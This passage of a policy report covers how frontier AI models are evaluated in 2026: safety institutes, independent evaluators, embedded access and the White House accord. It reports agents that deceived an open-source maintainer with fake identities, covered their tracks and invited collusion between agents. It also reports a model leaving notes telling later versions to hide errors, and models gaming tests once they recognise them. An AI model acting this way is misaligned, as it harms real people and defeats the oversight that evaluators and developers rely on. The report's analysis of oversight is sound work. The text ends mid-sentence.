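Evaluators who remove safeguards and give a model a hard target can cause harm themselves. This nearly happened in July 2026, when AISI was comparing two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. The models had open internet access, and AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

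Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

The most serious case began when a Mythos 5 agent looked for a way to complete its task through outside software. It submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

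The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team noticed it only on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet connections come from. The team shut down all the runs within an hour.

AISI attributed the incident partly to its own choices. An error in some task prompts led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its limits, though agents also misbehaved in runs without this error. Nobody monitored the evaluation as it ran. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the lack of any network sandboxing was the most surprising part of the account.

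AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, but such an instruction might not have been enough. When the institute replayed the scenario in October for its study *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Technical limits on what an agent can reach are therefore safer than relying on a better prompt.

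The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding real-time monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Some of these changes had taken effect by the time of the Zero Energy evaluation, since AISI kept the internet off and monitored the models separately. The router error shows that mistakes in setting up tests continued.

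AISI wrote these rules for itself and can change them, a weakness they share with developers' safety frameworks. The institute planned an independent review by METR, but it chose the reviewer and was still working out the review's scope with METR when it published its report. A requirement to notify an outside authority within a fixed time would be a stronger check, especially when an evaluator has models with their protections removed.

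### From safety institutes to measurement science

Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At the launch, members discussed testing, risk assessment and the dangers of AI-generated content, and announced more than $11 million for research on such content (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*).

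In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation, with public trust and wider adoption of AI as the main benefits. The narrower focus may have made it easier to keep the United States involved, since the Trump administration had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name. The drawback is that the network now says less about which risks are acceptable.

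The network has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. In the second exercise, in February 2025, members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. Automated graders produced fairly similar scores across languages, but human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially Telugu and Farsi. Based on lessons from the pilot, the organisers agreed on prompts for the cybersecurity tests in advance and ran the tests with Inspect, AISI's publicly available testing tool. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits these steps with making the analysis faster and more reliable.

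### Testing agents in nine languages

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Nine members took part, all except the United States. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cyberattacks, but does not name the models.

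For the first strand, two models attempted 156 tasks in English and the same tasks in eight translations: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as find a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Singapore ran the tests, and speakers of each language reviewed what the agents had done.

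The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. With 156 tasks, a score near 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between languages could easily be due to chance.

Two other models also graded the agents, and they disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One task was to transfer money out of stolen accounts, and the automated graders treated it as harmless. In other cases an agent started on a harmful request, then paused to ask a question. The human reviewers counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some automated graders passed it. The automated graders were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the human reviewers.

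Members also ran their own variations and sometimes got different results. South Korea varied temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on how safely the larger agent behaved. In the cyber strand, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two other models and found that higher temperatures significantly reduced one model's success. A setting that has no effect in one test may therefore still matter in another.

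To make the cyber results comparable, the three institutes started with the same two sets of hacking tasks, the same tools, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models process). Each institute then changed one setting at a time. The choice of task set affected scores most. Success rates levelled off before one million tokens, and doubling the limit to five million barely raised them.

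That last finding soon became outdated. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2025 limit. An institute that still used the old limit as a standard could have concluded that the model was unable to complete the attack. Shared methods for evaluating frontier models need regular revision because outdated methods may miss dangerous capabilities.

### What the common guidance covers

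The lessons from such exercises fed into a list of eight areas of agreement in February 2026 and the network's first best-practice guide that July. The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), takes its initials from the network's new name. It builds on NIST guidance and has three main recommendations for comparing models:

- Use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model.
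- Allow different prompts for different models if the aim is to find the best that each can do, and record every change.
- Check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample.

If an evaluator compares two models on biology questions and one misunderstands the standard prompt, the evaluator can reword the prompt for that model but must mark both models' answers the same way. Several of the safety frameworks METR compared had no provision for drawing out a model's best performance.

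The guide does not cover the tests that matter most for severe risks: attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It mostly leaves agents to other guidance, although members plan to work on agents next. Neither the Zero Energy evaluation nor Anthropic's trials with novices would fall within its scope.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares possible groups for writing standards. A small group of like-minded countries scores high on expertise and speed but low on legitimacy, while the international standards committee for AI includes a much broader range of countries. The network has ten members and does not include China, so it is close to the small group and has a similar problem with legitimacy.

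Influence is also uneven inside the network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's documented role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them, and Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automated graders were least reliable. Adan and colleagues found no record of either Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, though they could not tell whether this was by choice. They also found no published exercise after July 2025, and since then the network has produced more guidance than testing.

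### Functions of the institutes and the network

| Function | AISI and CAISI | International network |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-setting | None for developers; AISI sets rules for its own tests | None |
| Procedural | Agreements that give regular access to models; CAISI is the industry's main contact in the US government for testing | Regular meetings, with Britain as coordinator |
| Programme | Tests that combine developers' models with government staff and expertise | Three joint exercises, the last in July 2025 |
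| Standard-generating | Inspect and other testing tools; NIST guidance | Areas of agreement and a best-practice guide |

The programme function is strongest for the two national institutes. If AISI disappeared, OpenAI could still test its own models, but the NCSC would lose an independent source of evidence for its advice. If CAISI's agreements ended, the US government would lose its regular way of examining models before release, unless the 30-day review or a new industry body took over the work.

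There is good evidence that the institutes also generate standards, because other institutes use what they make. In the third joint exercise, members ran their cyber tests with Britain's Inspect and a version of one set of tasks made by CAISI, the US institute, although the United States did not take part. The network's guide is too recent to judge by its use. If a private evaluator followed it, or if two evaluators' results became comparable because both followed it, that would be evidence that it works as a standard.

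### Access without the power to regulate

Giving such institutes regulatory powers could make developers less cooperative. Developers now give them unreleased models, often without safeguards, and might be less willing to do so if the results could be used to fine them. A company might send only what the law required and leave the evaluators to work out how to get the best performance from the model.

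AISI's record gives some support to this view. In September 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised software attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Publishing this unwelcome finding evidently did not end its relationship with OpenAI, since AISI was still able to test GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's safeguards off for the December report.

A developer that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research that found evaluators who depend on a company's resources may avoid findings that put future access at risk, even if nobody censors them. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because an institute could soften its wording or choose an easier test without recording why. The December report is a weak test of AISI's independence, since its findings matched OpenAI's own rating and showed how capable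 the company's product was.

If developers withdrew, AISI and CAISI could still test open-weight models and buy access to the public versions of closed ones, but they could no longer examine closed models before release or without safeguards. In 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Evaluators limited to open models would therefore learn about a new attack capability months after it first appeared.

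A government could give evaluators a legal right to test frontier models without losing the benefits of cooperation. Evaluators would use this right only when a developer refused access, and a separate regulator would handle enforcement. Developers would still have reason to cooperate with the evaluators, but they could no longer end an inconvenient evaluation by withdrawing the model. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but it also enforces the rules. Australia's plan comes closer to this division because it separates the regulator from the institute that advises it.

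## Independent evaluators and the terms of their access

Third-party evaluators are private organisations outside a developer that test its models or check its safety practices. KNKX's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, cites an estimate of a few dozen such organisations worldwide. They need developers' consent as much as government institutes do, but have no ministry or agency to back them. They have to negotiate with the company they are assessing for access to each unreleased model, internal record and staff interview.

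### Testing a model and auditing a developer

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, studies whether AI agents could escape human control or speed up AI research, and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and investigates incidents. SecureBio, which built the Virology Capabilities Test, measures how much models could help with dangerous biology.

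Independent evaluators do two kinds of work. They test models to find out what the models can do or tend to do, and they audit developers by checking the controls, records and arguments that the companies rely on. For example, a test might show that a model can write working malware, while an audit might check whether the company's filters would stop a customer from getting that malware and whether its published risk report describes the filters accurately. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) makes a similar distinction between assessing capabilities and assessing mitigations, and thinks outsiders can help with both.

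Refusals can make even a simple test hard to interpret. SecureBio compared an unreleased model with older ones on questions about pathology and molecular biology. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, but scored higher than the new model on those they answered. Suppose a model answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 32 right. It scores 32% if refusals count as errors and 80% if they are excluded. The second figure is a better guide to what someone could learn after getting around the refusals, although the questions the model answers may be easier than the rest.

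SecureBio also keeps some questions entirely private. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the private ones, it may have seen the shared ones during training. Developers receive only summary scores, so they cannot train a model to answer particular questions.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to audits. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. For a review published in March 2026, METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

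In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had used a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey's sample size, wording and level of detail made the answers weak evidence of risk. Testing the model would not have exposed this flaw, because it was in the company's reasoning.

### Models that recognise tests

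Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may behave better as a result. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned in a statement quoted by KNKX that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded in the working notes it writes before answering, known as its chain of thought.

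A model may show no failures in an evaluation because it is safe or because it recognized that it was being tested. OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Evaluators can partly get around this by reading chains of thought and observing models during training or ordinary work. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outsider who could only send questions to the finished model would probably have missed this.

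Testing is still informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. But Mallen said it is very difficult to generalize test results much beyond the settings tested.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, is a network of twelve research organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance* and later commentary, the Forum released AEF-1 in December 2025, a document of about 19 pages on the minimum operating conditions for an independent evaluation. The document includes a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with their results.

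SecureBio, which helped write the standard, describes how it meets each of the five main parts.

| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Tests a version close to the one due for release; requests another without safety filters; says publicly if its access was inadequate |
| Few conflicts of interest | Lets some companies cover costs, but never accepts money that depends on the results; gives developers no control over its work; discloses other conflicts |
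| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its methods and controls the analysis and writing; shows developers the report before publication |
| Transparent methods and results | Reports which tests it ran, with what settings, on which versions of the model and over what period |
| Protection of sensitive information | Removes dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property; does not let developers remove unfavourable results; says whether redactions affect its conclusions |

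Some clauses set conditions on the relationship between evaluator and developer. Section 2.2, for example, requires that the developer did not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Others mainly require disclosure. Section 2.4, on conflicts of interest, covers shares in AI companies and staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation.

The standard also says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Nothing obliges a developer to provide them.

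### Four days with Astra

Before releasing its Astra model publicly, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate it. The AEF-1 standard says 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit the five days, but then received only four.

Four days can be enough to run a prepared set of questions, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result or write a new test after finding a weakness. It is too short for the kind of long study with human volunteers that Anthropic needed to assess its biological threshold.

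SecureBio disclosed all of these figures in its AEF-1 checklist. Readers who might have assumed that SecureBio had all the time it wanted can now treat a reassuring result with more caution and compare its access terms with those of other evaluations. The standard did not get SecureBio extra time or prevent OpenAI from giving it less than they had agreed.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, which is at most about ten business days. He expects the problem of short notice to get worse.

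AEF-1 therefore has a standard-generating function, because without it evaluators would have no common list of what to disclose. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have all used it, but all three had speakers on the programme of the AI Evaluator Forum's launch event, so this is weak evidence that the standard has spread beyond the people who made it. It would be stronger evidence if a developer gave evaluators 20 days because the standard recommends it.

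### Conflicts of interest

The disclosures have gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that the employment question covers only people who work for both organisations at the same time. It misses someone who has just left the developer, recently consulted for it or is waiting for a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

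One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company. The answer to the checklist question about simultaneous employment was still "No", which was accurate. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's report, so METR told readers more than that question required. An evaluator less interested in transparency could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks.

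The clause on control has a similar gap, because it applies to the company under evaluation and not to its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, in April 2025. OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

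*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that many of the forum's members also share people and funders, particularly charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. Shared funding means that twelve organisations may bring fewer than twelve independent points of view, though it does not show that anyone changed a result.

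According to KNKX, METR disclosed that it works in a building that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with those staff. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but said that access to unpublished models and free use of AI products gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

Some ties between evaluators and developers are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. A ban on all former employees might leave evaluators without enough specialists. Requiring evaluators to disclose jobs held within a fixed period, and to leave an evaluation if they are discussing employment with a developer, would reduce the pool of specialists much less.

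Evaluators' funding is a separate problem. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote two new state laws on evaluators, pointed out that they sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)). A 2025 article in Tech Policy Press proposed that frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum's members providing the initial money. Evaluators would then depend less on any single company, but they would still depend on the industry unless someone independent decided who received the grants.

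### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator's staff have continuing access inside a developer, close to that of employees. The idea gained support in September 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to give "employee-like access" to teams that could check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

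Within a week, more than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. No frontier company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
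- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be limited in time and restricted to critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Companies should not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, and its funding should be secure enough to survive them.
- Access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

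In mid-September, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's evaluators get employee-like access, but another part of the firm helps Anthropic promote its products to businesses. If that work is significant, the arrangement fails the letter's first condition. Press releases from the two companies did not address the potential conflict of interest.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) says that the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

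OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents them as pilots. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a different task for each group. Apollo examines whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

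The table compares four arrangements, including METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's research, which began in August.

| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's research assessment at Anthropic | Internal data, results from unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Its own conclusions | Any non-public information |
| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Reports that Anthropic cannot veto | Narrow redactions |
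| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, code, data and approved employees | Two reports; limits on what it learns from employees | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal tests | A report that excludes results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

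Transluce and METR take no payment for this work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI pays for computing power and provides equipment and a workspace. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for its assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

Two of OpenAI's restrictions could keep important findings from the public. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and it cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could report the gap if the logs showed it. If the logs were missing and OpenAI refused to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but could not publish the account.

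Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These may be a company's most capable models, and they never go through the scrutiny that follows a public release. The full findings will still go to a body with authority, OpenAI's independent Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

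Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though Amodei gave such checks as the purpose of embedding evaluators. Transluce's project is partly an audit because it examines OpenAI's tests, but a company with excellent tests can still ignore the results.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

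The most substantial product of this deeper access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the subject of the threshold the company said it had met in November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

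METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Its main measure was an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark results. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

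Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further reasons for caution: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic's rate of progress doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's speed is not the same as the company's.

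Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with an earlier model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that had not been released. Under a restriction like Transluce's, METR could not have published results on those models.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had seen no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident in that conclusion because its understanding had changed several times. The redactions make this finding, one of METR's least certain, especially hard for others to check.

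Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster. The safety argument is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the problem worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them safety alone would have justified.

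METR could at least say what kind of evidence was missing and which findings depended on it. Readers know they are relying on METR's judgement. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted evidence could check that judgement without revealing the roadmap to rivals.

METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report on the same day as the report. It agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the acceleration threshold. The review gave investors and the public an assessment from someone other than the company.

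### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees are an important source for evaluators because they know which records to ask for. A dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees can talk. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information.

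All three fired researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The company says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026).

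Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a legitimate rule against sharing certain information while trying to help an evaluator. The public statements do not establish what the three shared or whether OpenAI had authorised it. Mowshowitz notes that the three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so their contact with METR was part of an official project, but OpenAI may not have permitted every disclosure.

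Whichever account is right, employees who are unsure what the rules allow have a strong reason to say less to outside evaluators after seeing three colleagues lose their jobs. OpenAI later required employees to have approval before substantive discussions with Apollo. This could reduce the uncertainty for those on the approved list, but it also gives the company control over which employees the evaluators hear from.

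The three former researchers regard OpenAI's November programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and said its structure would make it easy for the company to hide what it wanted to. Balesni recalled that, in the week of the dismissals, outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access that the pledge should already have settled.

### Bargaining power

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. SecureBio's four days support this view, as does METR's agreement with OpenAI. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and an analysis of internal incidents, but the first phase covers only one training run.

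Evaluators can refuse poor terms, but refusing may hurt them more than it hurts the company. The evaluator loses access to the models it exists to study, while the company can look for another partner or rely on its own tests. Private evaluators, like the government institutes, may soften criticism to protect future access. AEF-1 includes questions about current ties but no good way to detect this pressure, as Bak-Coleman observes.

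METR's history with Anthropic is the best evidence to the contrary. In October 2025, METR reviewed a single pilot report. It published its critical review in May 2026, but the relationship continued and its access grew. By October 2026, it had spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and had staff with continuing access.

Months of continuing access also let a team follow up an odd result, learn which records exist and notice when the company changes its account, whereas a team with four days must run the tests it brought. Apollo and Transluce negotiated the right to describe the limits on their work, so a company that refuses them access now risks some bad publicity. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

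Evaluators' position has therefore improved, but mostly at the companies' discretion. Anthropic had its own reasons to welcome METR, since it was preparing for a stock market listing and asking for an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI expanded access after the Hugging Face attack damaged public trust. A company under less pressure might offer less, and neither developer has to renew its agreements.

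Even with better access, private evaluators cannot block a release, and neither can the government institutes. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as requiring companies to fix the problems testers find.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. Transluce would have access to more models and information about how test results affect decisions to release them, but the two organizations have not yet settled the details.

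## The White House accord and two other pledges of late 2026

METR, Apollo and the other embedded evaluators gained access to Anthropic and OpenAI through separate agreements with each company. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies made a more general promise of outside auditing in the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump also signed. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies that day to adopt the term, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

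Two more pledges followed within ten weeks. Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, and a British charity published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December.

### Who signed the accord

Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord, as did Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also lists people who attended the White House meeting without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and executives from AMD and Palantir.

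Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment. This was an overstatement, since Microsoft and Amazon, which develop frontier models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, had not made it. But the accord did include xAI and Nvidia, which are not Forum members.

### Four layers of controls

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main clauses. Each company promised four layers of "controls and audits":

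1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The clause names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done that summer.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
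3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text says that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

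| Clause | Main function | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Rule-setting | What counts as "robust"; which test results require action |
| Internal team | Procedural | Its powers and its independence from product staff |
| External auditor or evaluator | Procedural | Who qualifies, what they examine, how often, and who sees the report |
| Independent board committee | Procedural | What it must do about a serious finding |
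| Meetings on standards | Standard-generating | When they happen, how companies reach agreement, and whether anyone must adopt the result |
| Possible later legislation | None | Which steps, and when |

Most of the accord is procedural. Without the auditor clause, the companies would still have promised to keep controls, but not to let an outsider check them. The accord has no programme function, because each company finds its own auditor and the companies don't pool money or staff. The line about legislation creates no duty, though supporters of a bill could quote it if a signer later opposed the bill.

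National Law Review identifies the lack of detail about auditors as the accord's main weakness. The accord sets no qualifications for them, no test of independence, no method and no requirement to publish results. The government does not choose or approve the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signers also did not agree on a single testing method.

The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer builds a filter to block only the 20 most dangerous questions about pathogens, and it reliably blocks all 20, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended even though the model answers the twenty-first. Financial auditors can compare a company's books with published accounting standards, but AI auditors have no equivalent until the meetings on standards produce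 one, and even then the accord does not require companies to use it.

The accord is also weaker than the Seoul commitments in that it contains no risk threshold and no promise to withhold a model. A board committee could learn of a serious flaw, order staff to fix it and let the release go ahead in the meantime. But the Seoul signatories never promised a regular outside audit or gave directors a specific role. According to National Law Review, the committee could matter because the hardest safety decisions often involve conflicting commercial goals, and directors can overrule managers. Directors have less freedom at a company such as Meta, where the founder controls most of the votes and can replace them.

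The meetings on standards carry a legal risk because competitors who agree on how to develop their products may break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Chatbot subscribers filed one of those suits on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press.

### The December deadlines

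The accord named no federal agency to supervise it. Trump announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is one of its vice chairs. The task force had adopted its charter by 15 October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so it should appear in the first half of February 2027.

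The accord also contained no dates. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it owns. That evening the White House published a timetable, set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

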